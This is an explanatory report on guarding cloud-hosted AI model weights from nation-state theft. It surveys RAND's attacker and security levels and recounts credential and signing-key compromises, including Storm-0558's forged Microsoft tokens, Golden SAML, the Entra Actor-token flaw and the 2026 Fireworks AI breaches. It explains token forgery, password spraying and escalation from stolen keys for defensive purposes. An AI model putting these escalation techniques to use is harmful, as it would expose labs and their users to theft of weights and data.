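# Protecting cloud-hosted AI models from nation-state theft of credentials and keys

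## What guards the weights of a model that runs in a cloud?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, train and run their models on large cloud platforms, which are data centres full of computers that many customers rent and reach over a network. Protecting such a model from theft mostly means protecting some very large files, along with the passwords, keys and permissions that control who can read them. Criminals, competitors, disgruntled employees and states all have reasons to want these files. A nation-state attacker is a hacking group that works for a government or with its resources, and it can spend far more time and money on getting the files than anyone else.

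The files hold the model's weights. A neural network consists of simple, connected processing units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during training, the network makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and developing the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

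Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things the thief would still need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than a cent per thousand words. The other is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. A state with its own data centres should be able to meet both needs, though serving millions of users, as a lab does, would take a great many chips.

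### A copy without the safeguards

A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests, and the weights store the result of that training. Most of the lab's other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account, are outside the weights and don't apply to a copy that someone runs on other machines. The copy keeps the trained refusals, but they are weak protection. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users of these models can undo the safety training by training the model further on harmful examples.

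The developer cannot take back a stolen copy either. Hosting sites can remove a published model, but they cannot recall copies people have already saved. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise treats publication as the moment when developers lose control. Theft is worse for the lab in one respect, because a state has every reason to keep its copy secret and the lab may never learn of the loss. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) ranked the removal of safety precautions as a much more serious consequence than the loss of expensive intellectual property. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That is some comfort, but a secret theft could have gone undetected.

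### Where the copies sit, and who controls the machines

A model in use exists in many copies, which makes its weights harder to guard than a single copy in one vault. RAND (2024) distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises.

During training, the cluster regularly saves the weights to cloud storage so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work, and each save creates another file. Researchers need copies for experiments and further training. The finished model goes to inference servers, the machines that answer users' prompts. Each group of chips can serve only so many people at once, so a popular model occupies the memory of many groups. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, a practice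 she expected labs to scale back. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate method of attack and recommends that labs gather all copies on a limited number of systems that they control and monitor.

Commercial pressure, however, encourages AI companies to use several clouds. Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A computing contract does not prove that the provider holds a full set of frontier weights, but each provider that does adds its own administrators, login system and keys.

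Control of each of these clouds is divided among the cloud provider, the lab and outside vendors. The provider controls the buildings, the physical machines and the software that shares them among customers. It also runs the control plane, the part of the platform that creates machines, grants permissions and manages keys. The lab decides how to use what it rents, including which employees and programs have accounts, what each may read, and what code runs next to the weights. Outside vendors supply login services, monitoring tools and code libraries, and even a small vendor can give attackers a way in. One of RAND's examples is the American retailer Target, where intruders entered the network through a heating and ventilation contractor.

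A lab can configure everything correctly and still depend on the cloud provider's administrators and the provider's own keys. But even a provider with excellent security can do little to protect a lab that gives a contractor's account permission to read everything.

### One request, from login to chip memory

A request to read a weights file usually passes through much the same checkpoints on any cloud platform. Suppose an engineer at a lab wants to start a new inference server.

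The engineer first logs in through the identity provider, the service that checks who someone is. It requires a password and a second proof, such as a small hardware device that plugs into the laptop. A password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity or permission to a computer system. If the proofs are valid, the identity provider issues a token, a short digital pass containing a name and an expiry time, which other services accept in place of a new login. The identity provider signs the token with its signing key, a secret that nobody else should have. The other services hold a matching public key, which lets them check signatures but not make them.

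The engineer's software sends the token to the control plane and asks for a machine. The control plane checks the signature and the expiry time, looks up whether this engineer may start machines of this kind, and starts one. From here on no human takes part. The new machine works under a service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person, and the platform gives it a token of its own that lasts for minutes or hours. Older or more careless set-ups give programs an API key instead: a long secret string that the program sends with every request. It works like a password that nobody has to type, and many such keys stay valid until somebody remembers to cancel them. (The API keys that a lab sells to its customers are much weaker things. They buy answers from the model and give no access to its files.)

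The machine then requests the weights from the storage service, which checks the token and the service account's permissions. Permission to read the file is not enough, because the file is encrypted. The file's key is commonly stored next to it, encrypted under a master key that belongs to the key management service (KMS). The machine, or the storage service on its behalf, sends the encrypted key to the KMS, which checks permissions again, decrypts the key and sends it back. The master key stays in the KMS, often inside tamper-resistant hardware.

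The machine or the storage service uses the small key to decrypt the file. The machine then loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips, where by default they stay readable for as long as the model runs.

### Stealing a key and stealing the right to use it

The secrets in the path above fail in different ways. An intruder who has taken over the inference server, or copied its service-account token, still can't reach the master key. But the intruder can send the KMS a request to decrypt the small key, and the KMS will do so because the token is valid and has the right permission. That key then decrypts the weights, even though the security team could truthfully report that no encryption key has leaked from the KMS.

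If an intruder has only the right to use a key, the intruder's token expires, an administrator can withdraw the permission, and every use of the master key passes through a service that can log it. Someone who has copied an encryption key outright faces none of these limits and can decrypt a stolen file years later without contacting the cloud. Key rotation, the practice of replacing keys on a schedule, protects files that the lab encrypts afterwards but not copies already stolen. An encryption key is useless, however, to a thief who doesn't also have the encrypted file.

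Anyone who holds an identity provider's signing key can use it without an accompanying file. They can issue tokens in the name of anyone whose identity the provider verifies, and pass permission checks as that person. A Chinese group did much the same with a stolen Microsoft key in 2023.

This makes the identity provider a single point of failure, a component whose loss alone can open or stop the whole system. For example, a company with 500 employees and ten services, including email, source code, file storage and key management, would have 5,000 passwords if each service kept its own. A thief with one password could enter one account at one service. If all ten services instead trust a single identity provider, each employee needs only one login, which is convenient. But a thief who steals the provider's signing key can produce a valid token for any employee at any service.

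When each service has its own password, people reuse passwords and write them on sticky notes, and when an employee leaves, each service's administrator has to remember to close the account. Single sign-on, in which one login opens many services, reduces these problems, and RAND recommends it even at the lowest of its security levels. But it also makes the central login system a very attractive target. An attacker who compromises what RAND calls a "credentials authority" may gain access well beyond what the original break-in gave. RAND's example is the SolarWinds intruders, who forged tokens for Microsoft's cloud. Experts also told RAND about emergency accounts, held by operations or legal staff, that can reach every relevant encryption key in a system with otherwise layered defences. These accounts are also single points of failure, and they are less visible than a central login system.

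### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. It included a method if it found evidence of successful real use, if several experts reported uses that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

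The attack vectors fall into nine categories. An attacker may steal existing credentials, attack the access control system itself, bypass that system (for example through a misconfigured server), or run unauthorised code on an internal machine. The other five categories are weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and other unusual routes into networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence work such as bribery or planting job candidates.

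RAND then sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Class of attacker | Comparable operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: the system can probably stop amateur attempts. |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: the system can probably stop most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target. |
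| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3: the system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: the system can probably stop most standard operations by such institutions. |
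| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5: the system could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

OC4 is the lowest class that describes nation-state operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 operations of that size a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so a state can still use an OC2 method when a stolen password is enough. SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" withstand the matching class of operation, but for SL5 that claim need only be plausible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five classes unchanged when it extended the framework to research know-how, which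 is harder to guard than weights because it also exists in conversations and in people's heads.

RAND's experts scored each attack method for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The scores for stealing credentials are almost all high. Social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving access, scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Extending a foothold once inside also reaches 5 at OC3. Attacks on the access control system score lower. Exploiting flaws in its encryption or authentication scores 1 for the two lowest classes, 2 for OC3, and 3 for both classes of state operation. If the experts are right, a state's special advantage lies more in subverting the system that issues and checks credentials than in stealing passwords, which many other attackers can also do.

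These numbers are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. The numbers are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, and an attack counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so they are not the odds of a theft from a frontier lab.

RAND's protections start at login and move closer to the weights at each higher level. SL2 calls for hardware security keys at login and a key management system that holds all encryption keys. At SL3, more than one person must approve sensitive access, and staff work with the weights through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses processor features to shield the weights while the model runs. SL5 puts stored weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection.

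RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Making the layers independent is the hard part. If two checkpoints accept tokens from the same identity provider, a thief who holds the provider's signing key can pass both, so they amount to one layer against that thief.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a lab needs all these measures and whether they would be enough. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but at higher levels some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic. It presents a design that builders could implement today with proven technology, but the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make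 it better suited to national security and emergency work than to a public chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic, which run public chatbots, are at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

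## How can one stolen key open a whole cloud platform?

In the spring of 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft places in China read email at the US State Department, the US Commerce Department and 20 other organisations. Microsoft first called the group Storm-0558 and later renamed it Antique Typhoon. The group had a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted as genuine, so it didn't need anyone's password. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and some of the victims.

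### How a service checks a token

Most cloud tokens have three parts. The header identifies the signing method and the key. The middle part lists claims, which state who issued the token, whom it identifies, which service it is for and when it expires. The last part is the signature. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) shows a decoded Microsoft token. Its issuer claim identifies Microsoft's token service, and the token expires 24 hours after issue.

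The claims are ordinary text, and anyone can write some. The hard part for a forger is the signature. In RSA, a common signing method, the issuer first uses a public formula to reduce the header and claims to a number. Suppose that number is 4 and the issuer's private key is 7. The issuer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33, a number it has published. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The mail service knows only the public key, which consists of 33 and 3. It raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the number it worked out from the token, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the name in the token, the 4 becomes another number and the old signature no longer fits. Making a new one takes the private key. (With a number as small as 33, anyone could work out the private key from its factors, 3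 and 11. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits.)

This check proves that the claims were signed with the private key, but not who signed them, so a thief can use the key for what Microsoft (2023) calls token forgery.

A service has to check more than a token's signature. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020), from the internet's technical standards body, requires applications to reject any token signed with a key that doesn't belong to the issuer named in the token. Where one issuer serves several applications, each must also reject tokens meant for another.

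### Tokens that Microsoft had not issued

Storm-0558 had access to its victims' mailboxes by 15 May 2023, and perhaps earlier, since the usual logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft first estimated that about 25 organisations were affected, while the Cyber Safety Review Board puts the final count at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Much of this happened shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing.

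The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June through a log it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. Microsoft's investigators first assumed the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out not to be the source. On 26 June Microsoft found that the tokens had not come from its identity system and were signed with a consumer key it had created in 2016.

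Once investigators knew which key to look for, the search became much easier, because no Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key. Every request that fitted this pattern was therefore the group's work. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date the Board gives for the discovery. According to Microsoft's chronology, it blocked the use in web mail of tokens signed with the key on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked tokens already issued to consumer accounts on 3 July. The group then went back to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). Microsoft took this as a sign that the group had no other usable signing key, which is reasonable but not proof. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also taken other keys.

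The key could open far more accounts than the group targeted. According to the Board, the key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks together gave access to essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The Board found that the key could also have opened other applications, including some built by other companies, and the cloud security firm Wiz reached a similar conclusion in its own review. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only for email, and thinks the group kept its list of targets short to avoid detection.

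### Why a consumer key opened enterprise mail

Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations. The consumer system, designed more than 20 years before the intrusion, handles personal accounts such as Hotmail. The enterprise system, Entra ID (called Azure Active Directory until 2023), handles employees' accounts. Each system has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should not give access to a government mailbox.

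Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the separation broke down in small steps. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. From then on, a service that used the combined list had to check for itself whether a token was signed with the right kind of key. Microsoft's documentation explained this, but the code library it gave developers checked only that the signature was mathematically valid. In 2022, the mail system switched to the combined list, and its developers assumed that the library did all the necessary checking.

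So when the mail service received a forged token for, say, a State Department employee, it found the matching public key in the combined list, confirmed that the signature was valid, and opened the mailbox. The attacker didn't have to break any cryptography. The service had left out the check on the issuer's key that Sheffer had required two years before the switch.

A second flaw let Storm-0558 renew its access. One of the mail system's internal services would issue a new access token to anyone who presented an older one. Microsoft does not know when the group realised that a consumer key worked on enterprise mail, but guesses that the attackers experimented in test accounts.

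### A key from 2016, still trusted in 2023

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It had automated key rotation in its enterprise system and planned to do the same for consumer keys, but staff still replaced those by hand, infrequently. After a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert about the age of active keys.

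Leaving an old key in place is understandable, because a botched rotation can lock out millions of legitimate users within minutes, while the old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Microsoft describes the stolen key as "inactive", but that meant only that its own systems had stopped signing with it. An attacker could still use the key because other services accepted its signature.

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. If Microsoft had kept rotating its keys, automated the process or set up an alert for ageing keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If the mail system had checked the type of key, the group could have reached only consumer accounts. The Board thought Microsoft could also have caught the forgeries itself with an alert for tokens that did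 not match how its own software makes them.

The argument about rotation holds for this key, but it depends on when and how the group stole it. Rotation would have made a key copied in 2021 worthless well before spring 2023. But if the group had lasting access to where Microsoft kept its keys, it could have copied each new key as well.

### How did the group get the key?

No one outside the group is known to have found out how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key when Microsoft created it and that someone used a quantum computer to break the cryptography, and assigned teams to investigate all of them. Nine months later the investigation was still open.

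On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft said that a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to find faults. The software should have removed the key from the snapshot, but a timing error left it in. Staff then moved the snapshot from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, and scanning tools failed to detect the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

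The account of the engineer is better supported than the rest. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the sale. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a token from the device and used it to log in to Microsoft's corporate network. The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021, and the group looked for documents about cloud management and identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key. It links the two mainly because it knows of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network.

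Microsoft never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that the September post was wrong and admitted this to the Board in November 2023, but it corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft also withdrew its description of the timing error, which had affected whether the crash dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft still called an operational error, followed by theft through the engineer's account, its "leading hypothesis". This is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more probable than other explanations.

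Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in its post were "not material". The Board disagreed, and I think it was right, because customers who read in September that Microsoft had found and closed the hole had less reason to worry than if they had known it might still be open.

### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

Attackers had forged login tokens on a large scale before, using keys stolen from the victims themselves. In 2020 a Russian group known as APT29 entered many organisations through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software. Many large organisations run an identity provider on their own premises, and their cloud services trust it. The NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explains that this local system sends the cloud a signed message confirming that a user has logged in. The message uses a format called SAML, and the signing key is stored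 on the organisation's own servers.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that APT29 created tokens with compromised SAML signing certificates. According to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the same attack in an emergency directive, in which the attackers gained high-level access to a victim's internal directory, took the signing certificate and made their own tokens.

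The security company FireEye, quoted in Redmond Magazine's *FireEye Explains Nobelium Exploit of Active Directory Federation Services* (2021), said that anyone holding such a certificate can enter any connected application as any user and bypass multifactor authentication. The bypass works because the identity provider asks for the second proof of identity at login, and the cloud treats a forged token as evidence that login has already taken place.

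Attackers had used this method since at least 2017, according to an NSA advisory quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. The security company CyberArk released a tool to demonstrate it that same year. The advisory also describes a variant for attackers who cannot get the key. They gain administrator rights in the victim's cloud account and add their own certificate to the list that the cloud trusts. A lab that protects its signing key is therefore still vulnerable if attackers can change that list.

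Unlike Microsoft's mail system in 2023, the cloud services checked these tokens correctly and accepted them because the right key had signed them. But each key opened only one organisation's accounts, so the attackers had to break into every victim separately.

### A flaw that needed no stolen key

In July 2025 Mollema found a way to impersonate any user of almost any organisation on Entra ID without stealing a key. Microsoft's internal services use Actor tokens to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other. Entra ID signs the Actor token, but the service that holds it then wraps it in an unsigned token that names the user. Anyone with an Actor token could therefore put any user's name in the unsigned token for 24 hours.

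This was supposed to work only within one tenant, the walled-off area that belongs to a single customer. While preparing a conference talk, Mollema changed the tenant number in the outer token to that of another test tenant. He expected a refusal, but the only error was that the user did not exist. An old Microsoft interface for managing accounts, the Azure AD Graph API, was not checking whether the Actor token came from the same tenant as the user. When given a real user's number, the interface returned the other tenant's data. Mollema could get the necessary Actor token in an ordinary test tenant, so Microsoft's own identity system supplied the valid signature.

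An attacker could have impersonated a Global Admin, the most powerful kind of account in a tenant, and then taken control of the customer's email, files and rented machines. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema reported it on 14 July, Microsoft fixed it three days later, and the public learned of it in September.

Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse, according to Mollema, and ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw...* also reported no sign of exploitation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because issuing an Actor token left no log, and neither did reading a tenant's directory through the old interface. Changes to accounts usually left a record, but they would have appeared to come from a real administrator. SecurityWeek contrasted the flaw's potential for global harm with Microsoft's notice telling customers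 they did not need to do anything.

### What turns a key into a single point of failure

The damage a stolen key can do depends first on its scope. Microsoft had one key that signed tokens for all its consumer customers and, because of the flaw, for its enterprise customers too. Other providers divide this power. Oracle's cloud requires each customer to have its own key pair. Amazon gives each user or role separate secrets and derives narrow signing keys from them. The customer's software then signs each request, and the signature authorises only that action. Mollema thought it unlikely that the Entra flaw could cross from the public cloud into Microsoft's separate government clouds, because those have their own signing keys. Even when each key has a narrow scope, a thief who takes over the system that creates or stores the keys may get all of them at once.

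How long a key stays valid also matters. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests rotating keys automatically, for instance every month. If services stop accepting the old key as soon as the new one arrives, a thief who steals a monthly key at a random moment can use it for about two weeks on average. The key that Storm-0558 used was about seven years old. Short lifetimes help most against a thief who gets in once and then loses access, and much less against one who keeps access.

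Weak validation lets a key or token work beyond its intended scope. The mail system did not check which identity system a key belonged to, and the old Entra interface did not check which customer a token belonged to. The signature was valid in both cases, so testing signatures alone would not have revealed the mistake. The Board recommends that all of a provider's services use the same code to check tokens, so that individual developers do not have to remember every check. Getting that shared code right is then very important, but one library is easier to inspect and repair than dozens.

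The last problem is that forgery is hard to detect, because an attacker with a signing key can make tokens on a private machine without leaving a record in the identity provider's logs. Google records as many credentials as possible in a database when it issues them, and looks them up when somebody uses them. A forged token has no entry in the database, even if its signature is valid. The Board notes that this does not work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Some providers also put private markers in their tokens so that a forgery without them sets off an alarm, though a careful attacker could copy the markers.

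Google and other providers took this threat seriously after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009. Google has since linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, and Lawfare notes that these hackers have been practising this kind of attack for at least 15 years. The Board says that at least one major provider already uses each of the measures it recommends, so cost or difficulty is a poor excuse for ignoring all of them. But the Board learned about those measures mainly from the providers, and although it showed that they are feasible, it did not show that they would stop a determined state.

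### What this would mean for an AI lab

No public evidence connects any of these three cases to the theft of model weights. Any consequences for a lab are inferred and would depend on how the lab has set up its logins.

OpenAI has published more about this than most. It said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) that it built the identity system for its research environment on Entra ID (also reported in Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*). To reach storage that held sensitive weights, a researcher needed authorisation through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and time-limited approval from more than one person. The storage had private network connections, and outgoing traffic could go only to approved destinations. The arrangement may have changed since then. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity &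 Access Platform* describes identity systems that protect weights across several clouds.

If a state could forge tokens that such a lab's storage accepted, it could pose as a researcher who already had approval. The rule that several people must approve access would not stop it, because they would already have approved that researcher. If the approval system trusted the same identity provider, the state might also pose as the approvers. A forged token alone would not put the state on the lab's private network or get terabytes past the limits on outgoing traffic. For that, the state would need some other access, or would have to pose as an administrator and change the settings, which might leave traces.

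The 2025 flaw is a closer parallel to this scenario than the 2023 intrusion. Storm-0558 is known to have opened email, but no public evidence shows that its key could open Azure's storage or control plane. A Global Admin, by contrast, could grant themselves rights over a customer's Azure resources. If OpenAI's research environment still relied on Entra ID in the ordinary public cloud in July 2025, an attacker who knew of the flaw could probably have taken over its administrator accounts.

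One identity system can also accept another's tokens as proof of identity. OpenAI's developer documentation describes how a customer's software can exchange an Entra token for an OpenAI access token. These tokens let customers use OpenAI's services but don't give access to its model weights. But if a lab used a similar exchange internally, an attacker could trade a forged token from the first system for a genuine one from the second. The second token would have a proper record of issue, so a database check like Google's would find nothing wrong with it.

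A lab could avoid depending on Microsoft's keys by running its own identity provider, but it would then have to protect the signing key on its own servers. APT29 found its victims' keys on servers they ran themselves in 2020. The lab would face the same states as Microsoft with a much smaller security staff.

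## How do attackers get hold of credentials and keys?

How Storm-0558 got its signing key remains unknown, but companies have explained several other credential thefts in detail. Most of these intrusions began with something much less powerful than a signing key, such as an old password or a key that a company had lent to a supplier. The intruders then used it to find more powerful credentials.

### A guessed password and an old test application

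APT29, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign, broke into Microsoft's network in late November 2023. Microsoft, which calls the group Midnight Blizzard, disclosed the intrusion in January 2024.

The group began with a password spray, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts. Each account records only one failure, which avoids the lockout that usually follows several failed guesses on the same account. Microsoft's guidance for security teams, published that month, describes how the group made its spray even harder to detect. The group tried only a few passwords on a few accounts, and connected through home internet addresses to look like real users. One guess worked, on an account in an old test tenant that didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

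A test tenant should contain nothing of value, but this one contained an old test application (software with its own identity and permissions) that had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate tenant. The group took over the application and used it to give new applications of its own full access to mailboxes. It then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, apparently looking at first for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, more than six weeks after the break-in.

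Some of the stolen emails contained secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. In March 2024 Microsoft said the group was using what it had found to gain, or try to gain, access to source code and internal systems. It also said the group's password spraying had increased as much as tenfold in February.

A state intelligence service broke into one of the world's largest software companies using a method that amateurs also use. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped it. Forgotten applications are harder to deal with, because no person logs in as them, and nobody notices when their permissions are out of date.

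### The Fireworks AI breaches

Companies often give vendors credentials so that the vendors' software can fetch the data it works on. Intruders got into the systems of one vendor, Fireworks AI, twice in October 2026. Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and gives them tools to train and test their own.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to two company bulletins summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The intruder used the credentials to read customers' evaluation jobs' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Developers often put passwords and API keys in these variables to keep them out of the code, and the ones at Fireworks included keys and tokens that customers had stored with the company. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of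 access to customers' models, datasets or traffic.

On 9 November, after investigating with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the October breach had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and unfinished models.

Fireworks disclosed the second intrusion at the same time. An outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder went through that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. The breach included tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing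 systems since 25 October, according to 杨's report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). But as David points out, Fireworks has not said how the intruder got its internal credentials.

Reports that the breach reached model weights are well founded. Claims Journal quotes Fireworks as saying "incomplete models", and both David and 杨 describe them as incomplete model weights. It is unclear from their accounts whose models these were, whether "incomplete" means partly trained or only some of the files, and whether the intruder took copies. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the weights were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. No public evidence connects them to a frontier lab's main model. Still, this breach is closer to a documented theft of weights than any case Bengio and colleagues knew of in December 2025.

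### What the breaches did to Uber and Notion

On 7 October, the day after Fireworks began to contain the breach, someone used the vendor's credentials to read a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for Fireworks. Uber's security alerts did not go off. Uber heard from the vendor on 9 October and cut the connections. The intruder had reached images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 149,346. Uber had not identified any misuse of the data when it wrote to them, according to *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026).

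Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned of the problem much later. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a first warning on 2 November, when only artificial test data seemed to be affected. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning, and a day later it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. The affected data included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces, mostly without labels showing who wrote them. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into a chat.

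The harm from a vendor's breach depends largely on what the customer has given the vendor. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, which measured how people used the website for OpenAI's developer product. Mixpanel didn't need chats, passwords or API keys for this work, and OpenAI said the exported data contained none of them, though it did include limited information identifying customers.

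### What criminals at Fireworks can tell us about states

Fireworks blames a financially motivated criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. The evidence for this attribution is stronger for the first breach than for the second. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes both to criminals, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the second. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Bot Mutiny could not check the company's attribution.

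If Fireworks is right, criminals who wanted to resell access also reached unfinished weights, perhaps without looking for them. A state with more staff and patience could presumably have done the same. The case doesn't show that any state has tried, or that this method would work against a frontier lab, which can keep its best weights away from vendors like Fireworks.

It is also a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. An unauthorised program on a company's machines is fairly conspicuous, and so is stolen access that someone resells, because the victim eventually sees the bill. A spy who used a valid key to copy files and then left would have given Fireworks much less to notice.

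### From a read-only key to poisoned software

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, describes how an attacker got from one stolen credential to the next. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to one storage area. The area contained records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A small number of these records still contained credentials that had come up during the work. Fewer than 0.01 percent of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed this way.

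Starting from those credentials, the attacker got into online tools that Cursor used and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the cache that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace. At most 5,000 users may have received a tampered copy in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

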